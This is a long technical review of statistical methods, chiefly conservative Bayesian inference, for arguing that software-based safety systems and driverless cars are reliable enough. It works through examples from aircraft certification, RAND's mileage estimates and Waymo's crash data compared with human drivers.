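Strigini and Povyakalo show why belief in fault-freeness suits systems that must work for a long time. A fault-free program never fails through a design fault, so the probability of fault-freeness is a lower limit on the chance of a failure-free lifetime of any length. If a system will face 10,000 demands, 90% confidence that it will survive them all requires a pfd of about 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability that it has no faults gives at least the same confidence, even over a million demands.

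They also found the worst case when the assessor states only the probability of fault-freeness. The worst-case prior again has two points, one at zero and one at the pfd that makes future survival least likely given the test. Suppose a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without a failure. With a 50% prior probability of fault-freeness, the chance of another such year is at least 83%, and with 90% it is at least 97%. The ignorance prior that Littlewood and Strigini used in 1993 gave only an even chance of lasting as long again. The improvement comes entirely from the belief in fault-freeness. For a future much longer than the past record, the worst-case chance falls back towards the prior probability of fault-freeness, 50% or 90%.

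Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that aircraft certifiers already reason in this way without giving numbers. The aviation software guidance lists 71 assurance objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical of the four levels. On their account, meeting more objectives gives certifiers more confidence that the software has no faults of the relevant kind. Flight tests before certification might supply only about 1,000 flights, against 100 million or more in the life of a successful aircraft type. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those flights are free of failures, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet.

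This would explain how certification can work even though nobody can test for a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Rushby and colleagues call it the first scientific explanation of the practice, but they only proposed experiments to test it. For example, they wanted to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of a flaw those objectives address. They also wanted to count systems in service that had never failed in that way. The explanation works only if the resulting probabilities are high enough.

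Belief that a system is fault-free can also help when a plant has two protection systems and engineers cannot assume that they fail independently. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) describe a solution published earlier by Littlewood and Rushby. If one system has a known pfd and the other is simple enough that it may be perfect, the chance that both fail is at most that pfd multiplied by the probability that the simple system is imperfect. With a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and a 1% chance of imperfection, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100,000.

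Under worst-case assumptions, testing can do little to raise an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect. Suppose an assessor gives 90% probability to perfection, 5% to a pfd above 1 in 1,000 and 5% to something in between. The least favourable prior puts that last 5% on a pfd too close to zero for testing to detect. Endless failure-free testing then rules out a pfd above 1 in 1,000, but it cannot distinguish a perfect program from one that fails too rarely for any test to reveal. The assessor's confidence in perfection can therefore never exceed 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or 94.7%. If the assessor starts with 50% on perfection and 1% on a pfd above 1 in 1,000, the limit is 50.5%.

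### Stating more about the prior

Each of these results needed a separate proof for a particular set of beliefs. Salako and Muhammad solved a general version in which the assessor divides the possible pfds into any number of ranges, gives each a probability, and then observes any mixture of successes and failures. The assessor wants to know the chance that the system will handle the next m demands correctly. The least favourable prior puts each range's probability at a single point, usually one end of the range. When the point lies inside the range, solving an equation locates it.

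Salako and Muhammad used the solution to examine the uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean demands give an 82% chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. They kept only the weights this prior gives to three ranges of pfd: up to 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior with those weights, it takes 51,882 clean demands to reach the same 82%. If one demand fails, it takes 9,681 demands in total under the uniform prior and 56,634 under the worst one.

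If no failures have occurred, an assessor who adopts the full uniform prior needs less than a tenth of the testing that CBI requires, only because of how the prior spreads belief within the three ranges. An assessor who chose the uniform prior to express ignorance would have no evidence for that spread. As an assessor divides the scale into finer ranges, the CBI answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one, so CBI lets assessors use as much of a prior as they can defend.

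If an assessor's stated beliefs are very vague, specifying only two ranges, even one failure makes the worst-case chance of future success zero, however many demands the system has handled correctly. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too pessimistic. In their view, the zero means that the stated beliefs and the data together do not rule out a very unreliable system.

### No prior is conservative for every purpose

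Bishop and colleagues warned in 2011 against using the same least favourable prior for every question about a system. A prior that is worst for one measure of safety generally gives optimistic answers for another. Zhao and colleagues later plotted the resulting errors.

The confident assessor from the earlier example is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000 and has now seen 100 clean demands. The lowest confidence this assessor could have in a bound of 1 in 1,000 is 91%, which comes from placing the remaining 10% of the prior probability just above that bound. The highest expected pfd is about 1 in 2,000, which comes from placing that 10% at about 1 in 96 instead.

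Using either prior for the other's quantity makes the system look safer than the stated beliefs justify. The prior built for the expected pfd gives 96% confidence in the bound, enough to pass a 95% threshold that the correct worst case fails. The prior built for the bound gives an expected pfd of about 1 in 5,500, which understates the worst case by a factor of 2.7.

The uniform prior can mislead in a similar way. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who gives a 50% probability that the system has no faults and spreads the other 50% uniformly over every possible pfd. Before testing, the average pfd of a faulty system under this prior is one half. After 1,000 demands without a failure, however, the prior gives a 99.95% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. The worst-case prior with the same 50% belief that the system has no faults gives 83%.

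How conservative CBI is also depends on the model of testing it assumes. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) apply CBI when the assessor doubts that trials are independent. They find that a growing record of success eventually lowers confidence in the system unless prior confidence is high enough. They also describe cases in which a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with some.

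An example makes these findings less surprising. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and independent trials has only a 37% chance of handling 10,000 demands without failure. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, in which every trial repeats the result of the one before, has a 99.9% chance of doing so. A very long failure-free run can therefore favour the worse system, whereas an isolated failure would at least show that the trials do not all repeat the same result.

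### Robust Bayesian analysis and imprecise probability

Well before 2011, statisticians doing robust Bayesian analysis calculated the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that a set of priors allows. If the two are close, the choice of prior within the set hardly matters. After 1,000 clean demands, confidence in the 1-in-1,000 bound can be anywhere from 96% to 100% under the confident assessor's statement, and from 21% to 100% under the doubtful assessor's. Both ranges reach 100% because the unspecified weight could all lie between the goal and the bound.

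A robust analyst would say that the doubtful assessor's evidence leaves the question open. An assessor using CBI looks only at the lower figure and asks whether it is good enough to accept the system. Salako and Muhammad relate this to a decision rule called Γ-maximin, under which a decision-maker judges each option by its worst expected result over the whole set of priors. This one-sided approach is reasonable for a safety regulator, who has more to fear from approving a bad system than from delaying a good one. It would be less suitable where delay also leads to deaths, because it doesn't account for them.

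Imprecise probability goes further and lets people state probabilities as ranges. An assessor who can't defend a θ of exactly 90% might still be willing to say that it lies between 60% and 90%. The cautious calculation then uses 60%, and the lowest confidence in the bound after 1,000 clean demands is 79%. Salako and Muhammad suggest adding such ranges to CBI in future work. This would let assessors be more honest about θ, but it would require longer tests.

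### Does anybody believe a two-point prior?

An obvious objection to CBI is that its priors are absurd. No engineer thinks a system's pfd must be either exactly 1 in 10,000 or slightly above 1 in 1,000. If the point of Bayesian inference is to revise one's beliefs, it seems odd to start from beliefs nobody holds.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are the stated constraints, such as 90% confidence in the goal. The two-point prior is just the member of the permitted set that gives the lowest answer. This reply works if the assessor has no other relevant beliefs. Usually, though, an assessor who looked at the two-point prior would reject it, and a worst case taken over priors that the assessor rejects is more pessimistic than it needs to be.

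In their 2015 paper, Zhao and colleagues accept this point and propose "pruning" the set of priors. They argue that, in most cases, no reasonable assessor would give a 20% chance to a pfd of exactly 0.1234, or declare some value between 0 and 1 impossible. They discard priors with either feature and then, as an illustration, keep only those from the Beta family. For an assessor with 50% belief in perfection and 1% belief in a pfd above 1 in 1,000, this pruning barely helps. After 100,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case belief in perfection is still 50.5%, because the remaining priors can concentrate their probability near 0 and 1. When Zhao and colleagues also exclude these U-shaped priors, the worst-case belief rises to 96.4%.

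The data are the same in both calculations, so the whole rise comes from a decision about which shapes are reasonable. Zhao and colleagues insist that assessors must make this decision before they see the test results, because discarding priors for their embarrassing consequences would corrupt the assessment. They also concede that a regulator could fairly reject the Beta family as too restrictive. Pruning answers the objection, but it reopens the argument about the prior's shape, which CBI was supposed to avoid.

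### From the prior's shape to θ

Another objection is that CBI only moves the dispute from the shape of the prior to the value of θ, which strongly affects how much testing is needed. The doubtful assessor needs almost seven times as much testing as the confident one, although both use the least favourable prior. The choice of ε also matters. If the confident assessor could justify 90% confidence only in a goal of 1 in 2,000, the test would grow from 830 demands to about 1,500.

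This objection is correct, but the remaining dispute is narrower and easier to follow. The parties argue about one probability with a plain meaning, and they can calculate how much testing each change in it would save. CBI can also check a more detailed argument. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a regulator compare a developer's prediction with the worst case to see how much of the predicted reliability depends on the developer's particular prior.

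Evidence for θ is harder to find. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a company might show that the same process had repeatedly produced fault-free products of similar complexity, or that its checks were known to catch a high percentage of faults. In both cases, as Littlewood and Strigini had found with development records, nobody can be certain which past products succeeded. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore propose a weaker claim, that past products had pfds very close to zero, and apply worst-case reasoning to it. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) also draws on the operating experience of similar earlier systems.

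Regulation has given little guidance on how confident an assessor should be. Bishop and colleagues note that IEC 61508 specifies failure probabilities for critical software but not how confident anyone must be that a product achieves them. British safety law already required risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. During the discussions of the nuclear study group set up after Sizewell B, someone suggested a matching principle, "as confident as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted it by 2011, although the nuclear regulator's principles by then required independent checks to build confidence in a safety system.

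Evidence about how well development methods work was still scarce in 2013, so Strigini and Povyakalo expected their approach to be useful mainly to organisations that collect good data on their own products. Such an organisation might have enough evidence to satisfy itself or to support a claim to its regulator.

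## From 2016: how many miles prove a driverless car safe

By 2016, developers of driverless cars had tested them on public roads and presented their mileage to the US Congress. Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which were fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a report that year for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars are safe.

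### RAND's three tests

Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. This is a fatality rate per mile (pfm) of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

Their first test asks how far the cars must drive without a death to show, with 95% classical confidence, that their pfm is no higher than the human one. This is the same classical calculation as for the reactor. With the human pfm as F, it gives

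n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock therefore added two tests that allow for deaths. To estimate the pfm to within 20%, testers have to wait for about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. To show that the cars are safer than humans, the distance depends on how much safer they are. If their true rate is λ and the human rate is H, it is

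n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]².

The constant 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars are 20% safer than humans, the test requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the 100 cars. If they are 5% safer, it requires 215 billion miles. Dropping the second constant reduces the 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but then cars that really are 20% safer fail the test half the time.

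Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same tests need far fewer miles. The table gives RAND's results at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| Test | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
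| Detect a 20% improvement on humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, tests of selected scenarios and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. They warned that even with all of these, it might be impossible to establish that the cars were safe before the public started using them.

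### How a prior shortens the drive

RAND's calculation leaves out what people know about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) includes some of that knowledge by applying conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to the same human baseline. Zhao and colleagues extended the work in 2020.

In their example, a company aims to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers. The engineering goal, ε, is therefore 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the claimed bound, p, is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The CBI formula for a record without failures then gives the distance needed for 95% posterior confidence in the claim:

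n ≈ [2.944 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] ÷ (1.079 × 10⁻⁸).

Zhao and colleagues report the results for a prior confidence, θ, of 10% and 90%. The other rows come from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer (θ) | Miles without a death | Time for RAND's 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 22 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 12.5 years |
| 80% | 144 million | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 3.2 years |
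| 94% | 18 million | 10 months |
| 95% | none | none |

RAND's 275 million miles is almost the same as the figure for a θ of 50%. RAND's method divides ln 20 by p, while CBI with even prior odds divides ln 19 by p − ε, and the two results differ by less than 1%. So in the worst case, RAND's 95% can be read as the probability that the car is as safe as a human driver only by someone who gave the car about an even chance of being 100 times safer before it had driven a mile, a prior few people would call neutral.

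The 69-million-mile test is also easy to pass. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would complete it without a death 47% of the time. Passing therefore only about doubles the odds that the claim is true, from the assessor's initial 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with a θ of 95% already has odds of 19 to 1, so no driving is necessary.

### After the first death

Zhao and colleagues then compared methods for a fleet that has killed people. They considered two cases, one death and 43 deaths, and chose a different bound for each. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence.

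| Method | One death, bound 62% below the human rate | 43 deaths, bound 20% below the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND's formula) | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| CBI, θ = 90% | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical row looks more lenient than it is because RAND's formula tests only whether the car beats human drivers, while the Bayesian rows require confidence in the stricter bound. Under the uniform prior, supporting only the easier claim after 43 deaths requires about 5.1 billion miles, close to RAND's figure. The miles required under the two ignorance priors differ by about a fifth after one death and by 1% after 43.

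CBI requires far more because, after a death, its least favourable prior puts the favourable 90% of probability at the lowest pfm the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at 10⁻¹⁵, or one death in a quadrillion miles. It is hard to accept that CBI barely supports the claim that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers when its record, 43 deaths in 78.9 billion miles, is 20 times better than theirs.

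Zhao and colleagues argue that the extra caution is in the public interest because it keeps unnoticed optimism out of the prior. But the required distance now depends heavily on the assessor's lower limit. If that limit were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, the distance required after one death would fall from 3.9 billion miles to 2.2 billion.

The same problem affects a company that attributes a first death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. Suppose it began with a θ of 90% and, after 69 million miles, had just reached 95% confidence that its car was as safe as a human driver. Under CBI, it would need about 1.5 billion more miles without a death to make up for the first one. If the regulator let it place all 90% exactly at the engineering goal, about 430 million more would be enough. When the earlier record is very long, the extra distance levels off at 1/ε, about 9.2 billion miles, whatever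 θ is.

### What could justify 90%?

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on safety monitors. A driverless car uses machine learning to recognise its surroundings, and nobody had a method for proving such software correct. A monitor that only has to bring the car safely to a stop can be much simpler, so engineers could check it with conventional methods. Simulated driving without failures could raise θ further, as far as people trust the simulator.

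Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, is much less hopeful about the components. He cites work in which leading object-recognition systems detected only about 80% of objects, and he describes safety monitors as far from perfect. Both points make it harder to argue for a high θ from the design alone, but they don't establish the accident rate of a complete car, which can look at the same object many times and with several sensors.

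The record of earlier cars could not justify a 90% prior either. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini used for development methods would require eight earlier products, all of which had met the goal. It takes about 27 billion miles without a death to show, with 95% classical confidence, that even one car is 100 times safer than human drivers.

Some developers have pointed to a fall in "disengagements", in which control passes from the car to a human test driver and which provide more plentiful data. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this trend as evidence of safety. As a car improves, its test driver may come to trust it and fail to step in when necessary. A company that expects others to judge it by disengagements also has a reason to reduce them, even in ways that don't make the car safer.

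The company has to convince itself first, because it needs a fairly high θ before it can responsibly put the car on a public road, but it may not have to convince many others. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, the federal guidelines for developers were voluntary, which Kalra thought might reflect uncertainty about what standards to apply and how to test for them. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, judges each software release against its own safety framework and explains the process in a safety case.

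A regulator who shared the doubtful assessor's θ of 10% would ask for 476 million miles, while a confident company would offer 69 million. RAND argues that holding the cars back until they are nearly perfect could lead to more deaths, because widespread use would let them improve faster. If the cars are as good as the company believes, human drivers will go on killing people at the old rate while the extra 407 million miles are driven.

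### What the fleets' records had settled by 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. That total is very close to the distance RAND had calculated for a fleet without deaths, though Waymo drove those miles while running a taxi service rather than in a test before launch.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

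The next table combines the two sources. Its last column, calculated from their figures, gives the factor by which the record multiplies the odds that Waymo's crash rate is half the human rate rather than equal to it. The calculation assumes that crashes are independent and that the human benchmark is correct.

| Outcome | Source | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Change in the odds |
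|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues | 64 | 203 | more than 10²⁴ |
| Property damage only | Teoh and colleagues | 43 | 118 | about 4 × 10¹² |
| Any injury | Waymo | 183 | 1,024 | more than 10¹⁶⁰ |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 3 | 58 | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| Death | Teoh and colleagues | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

For property damage and injuries, the data outweigh any reasonable prior. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against the lower rate of serious injury would, after seeing the data, end at almost 500,000 to one in favour. The remaining disputes about these outcomes concern the quality of the data and the comparison with human drivers.

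For deaths, the conclusion still depends on the prior. Human drivers covering the same 50 million miles would have had a one-in-three chance of being in no fatal crash, so Waymo's lack of fatal crashes over that distance is weak evidence. Its longer record helps, but not enough to make assessors with different priors agree. Suppose one person assigns 90% probability, and another 10%, to a pfm 100 times lower than the human one, and both assign the rest to a pfm just above RAND's human rate. After 271.3 million miles without a death, they would be 99.4% and 67% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. After one death in that distance, they would be 63% and 2% sure.

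The record also gives reason to doubt the prior belief that a car could be 100 times safer. If Waymo's cars were that much better at avoiding serious injuries, the expected number of crashes with a serious injury or death over this distance would be 0.6, and the chance of three or more would be about 2%. A car is unlikely to be that safe partly because it can't prevent every crash somebody else causes, however good its software is. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of its 64 reportable crashes.

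The argument works with a less ambitious goal. If the company aims for a car ten times safer than human drivers and θ is still 90%, the required distance rises only from 69 million miles to 76 million. A company would do better to choose this goal and work on the evidence for θ.

### Choosing the human benchmark

An assessor who wants a favourable answer can get one through the choice of human crash rate as well as the choice of prior. The first decision is what to count as a crash. Waymo had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that no human driver would report to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They kept 64 of the 372 involving Waymo cars with no driver. If they had kept all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have been 83% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower. Counting them all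 would be plainly unfair to Waymo, but the difference shows how much the result depends on a judgement that Teoh and colleagues call subjective.

The choice of area can greatly change the human crash rate used for comparison, as it does in San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. The same adjustment brings the two sources within about 2% of each other in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but it raises Teoh and colleagues' San Francisco figure only to 1.87.

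The rest of the difference is probably geographic. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo's approach seems closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it greatly increases the estimated benefit. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes, about 500 of them in the Bay Area. Using the IIHS rate of 1.87 for the Bay Area would reduce the total to about 440. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable is also a problem in San Francisco. Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark, so the choice affects only the size of the benefit.

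The result also depends on which humans the car is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving aggressively, and Streetsblog USA called that standard "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe", though they defend it as a measure of how people actually drive. In RAND's data, drunk drivers were involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Leaving out those crashes, and assuming drunk drivers cover a negligible share of the miles, lowers the human rate to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raises RAND's requirement from 275 million miles to about 466 million. Waymo compares its cars with a model of an alert, sober driver in simulated conflicts, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated.

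As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out, driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This biases the comparison in Waymo's favor, but not by enough to explain its advantage. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the others, Waymo's rate of crashes with a known or possible injury would still have been about two-thirds below the human rate.

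The choice of benchmark can change whether a driverless fleet appears safer than human drivers on deaths. RAND's benchmark is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on all American roads. The IIHS data give about 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets in the areas where Waymo operates. The second figure is higher partly because it counts a two-car collision twice, once for each vehicle. This is the right way to count when comparing human drivers with a single fleet, because the fleet's record includes every crash involving any of its cars.

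Waymo's headline figures put deaths and serious injuries in one category, which includes about three crashes. The table shows the probability, under a uniform prior, that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below each benchmark, depending on how many of the three were fatal. It applies the benchmarks to all 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes | Against RAND's national rate | Against the IIHS city-street rate |
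|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 79% | 98% |
| 2 | 57% | 94% |
| 3 | 34% | 85% |

With one fatal crash, the cars pass a 95% threshold against the city-street rate but fall far short of it against the national rate. Someone who chose the benchmark after seeing the record could therefore decide whether the cars pass, as could someone who chose the prior after seeing it.

Companies can also choose whether to publish the mileage needed for a comparison. American law requires them to report crashes but not miles, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because it publishes its mileage voluntarily. Cruise, a competitor, had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation before it stopped in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without standard mileage figures, nobody can meaningfully compare that number with Waymo's 64. Because only Waymo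 publishes its miles, its good record is weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

### When miles are not alike

RAND's tests and CBI both treat all miles alike. Popov calls this a "black-box" model and argues that it can make even CBI too optimistic. The risk of an accident differs between a clear motorway and a wet city street, and the share of driving done in each can change. In his alternative, the assessor states a separate prior for the accident rate in each operating condition and another prior for the mix of conditions, then updates all of them as the car drives more miles. The overall accident rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by the mix.

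His invented example has five conditions and uses unrealistically high accident rates to keep the numbers manageable. Before the test, the assessor expects 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles in the worst condition and expects 10% of the driving to take place in it. Five cars then drive 100 miles each without an accident, but 127 of their 500 miles are in the worst condition instead of the expected 50.

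The clean miles lower the expected accident rate in the worst condition to 4.7 per 1,000 miles, but they also raise that condition's expected share of future driving to 23%. The overall expected rate therefore rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles, even though there were no accidents. If the expected mix of conditions had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen to 1.95. A black-box calculation uses only the total of 500 clean miles, so it can only make the assessor more optimistic.

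The forecast in Popov's example rises because the method treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. That is reasonable for a taxi service, because customers decide where the cars go. If engineers had deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, the miles would be poor evidence of the future mix of conditions, and the rise would be unjustified. Popov's method also assumes that driving in one condition gives no information about driving in another. It needs six priors, while CBI needs one belief and a lower limit, so a company and its regulator have more to disagree about.

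His criticism still applies to the large mileage totals that driverless fleets report. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and comes from cities with hardly any snow. Nearly half of its reportable crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have similar reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark for the districts its cars visit, but it lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day. A car could therefore have an excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles and still be dangerous in a condition it has rarely driven in.

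## From 2020: priors inherited from earlier versions, and weak data

A driverless car rarely stays the same for hundreds of millions of miles. Developers update its software and send it to new cities, and after each change it is unclear how far the old record applies. Repeating the whole test every time would be too expensive, so developers want to carry over some confidence from the previous version, as language model developers do when they argue from a predecessor's record. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to work out how much confidence developers can carry over.

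### A second belief, about the change

The assessor starts with the same θ as before, here 90% confidence that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor adds a second belief, φ, the probability that the new version's fatality rate per mile is no higher than the old version's. The same model covers an unchanged car that moves to a new city, with φ as the probability that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one.

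The claim is that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior now has three points, each of which gives a rate for both versions.

| Old version | New version | Prior weight | Chance of 69 million clean miles by the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the engineering goal | At the engineering goal | θ + φ − 1 | 99% |
| Just worse than human drivers | Just worse than human drivers | 1 − θ | 47% |
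| Almost perfect | Just worse than human drivers | 1 − φ | almost 100% |

Only the first row supports the claim. If the old version has driven n miles without a death and the new one m miles, the lowest possible confidence is very nearly

(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ ÷ [(θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ].

With φ at 99%, the three rows start with weights of 89%, 10% and 1%. After 69 million clean miles by the old version, the products are 0.883, 0.047 and 0.010. Confidence in the new version is therefore 0.883 ÷ 0.940, or about 94%, before it has driven at all. The new version must drive 19 million clean miles to reach 95%.

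The next table applies the formula to other values of φ. The last column gives the shortest test of the new version that could be enough, however long the old version's clean record is.

| φ | Confidence in the new version after 69 million old miles | New miles needed for 95% | Fewest new miles needed with any old record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none | none |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million | none |
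| 95% | 90% | 72 million | 16 million |
| 90% | 84% | 117 million | 85 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million | 161 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the figure for 80% as about 170 million miles. Their calculation concerns parity with human drivers, but at one point they mistakenly describe those miles as showing that the car is 100 times safer than humans. That figure of 100 comes from the prior belief about the old version.

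If φ is 100%, miles driven by either version count equally. If φ is below about 95%, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million its predecessor needed, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues argue that the assessor can't ignore the old version and apply the 69 million figure to the new one, because that figure depends on 90% confidence in the engineering goal, which the assessor has stated only for the old version. Anyone with separate evidence that the new version meets the goal should add it to the argument.

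The two doubts add up, so a 10% doubt about the old version and a 20% doubt about the change leave only 70% on the case in which both versions are good. If φ is at or below 1 − θ, the doubts total at least 100% and can cover every possibility. The worst-case confidence in the new version is then zero, and no amount of clean driving by either version can raise it. For an assessor with a θ of 90%, this happens only if φ is 10% or less, but for the doubtful assessor, whose θ is 10%, it happens whenever φ is 90% or less.

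### Why a long clean record can weaken the case

At first, the old version's clean miles help the case for the new one, because they make it less likely that both versions are worse than human drivers. But they don't reduce the weight on the third row, in which the old version is almost perfect and the change has made the car dangerous.

If the old record becomes extremely long, it starts to favour that third row. A car at the engineering goal would have about one death in 9.2 billion miles, so a clean record several times that long would be surprising for such a car but not for an almost perfect one. The record is then evidence that the old version was even better than its developers intended, and the worst-case prior links this possibility to a bad new version. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" stage.

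With φ at 99%, the new version needs no testing if the old one has between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles. Beyond 14 billion, every 99 further clean miles by the old version add about one mile to the testing the new version needs. With φ at 80%, the old version's record stops helping at only about 358 million miles.

In practice, the limit in the table's last column matters more than the stage beyond 14 billion miles, which is too remote to affect today's fleets. With a φ of 80%, the new version must drive at least 161 million miles, because the old version's driving gives no evidence about whether the update made the system less safe.

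### Improvement whatever the starting point

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) discuss this effect and another odd one. In an earlier example, confidence in the new version fell below its initial 90% after the old version's first success. Confidence recovered after about ten million successes, peaked at around 500 million and then declined. It fell at first because the worst-case prior gave some probability to the combination of an old version that always fails and a new version that is safe. The old version's first success ruled out this combination, which had supported the claim about the new version.

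Both effects arise because φ is an overall probability. An assessor who is 80% sure that the new version is no worse has not specified where the other 20% falls, so the worst-case prior can put all of it on cases where the old version is excellent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement, where the assessor must be willing to give the same φ whatever the old version's true failure rate is.

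They illustrate the difference with two kinds of change. In one, a company replaces a system with another built by stricter methods, which past experience shows usually produce systems that are at least as good. This supports only the weaker belief, because the old system might be unusually good. In the other, engineers keep the old system and add an independent safety monitor that can intervene. If the monitor works as designed, the new system can fail only where the old one would also have failed, so it is at least as safe however good the old one was. The remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or the analysis.

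Under unconditional improvement, confidence in the new version keeps rising as the old one's clean record grows. It approaches a limit of

φ(1 − ε)ᵐ ÷ [φ(1 − ε)ᵐ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ],

where m is again the number of clean miles the new version has driven. This is the CBI formula for a single version with φ in place of θ. An unlimited clean record for the old version thus gives the new one a prior confidence of φ and no more. With φ at 80%, the new version would therefore still need 144 million miles, the same as a single version with a θ of 80%.

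The argument then depends on the evidence for φ. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues suggest checking how often past changes that engineers had verified as safer turned out to do harm. They expect φ to be higher than θ in many cases, because extra safety channels rarely make a system less safe, while machine-learning systems often fail more than their developers would like. That seems reasonable for an added monitor, but it is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, which may handle some situations better and others worse.

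A falling rate of problems is not enough to justify a high φ either. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average even though some updates make it less reliable. A forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until the next failure. They suggest testing each version in simulators before release, rerunning a library of past test cases, and perhaps restricting how the system learns. The developer controls all of this evidence and much of the evidence for θ.

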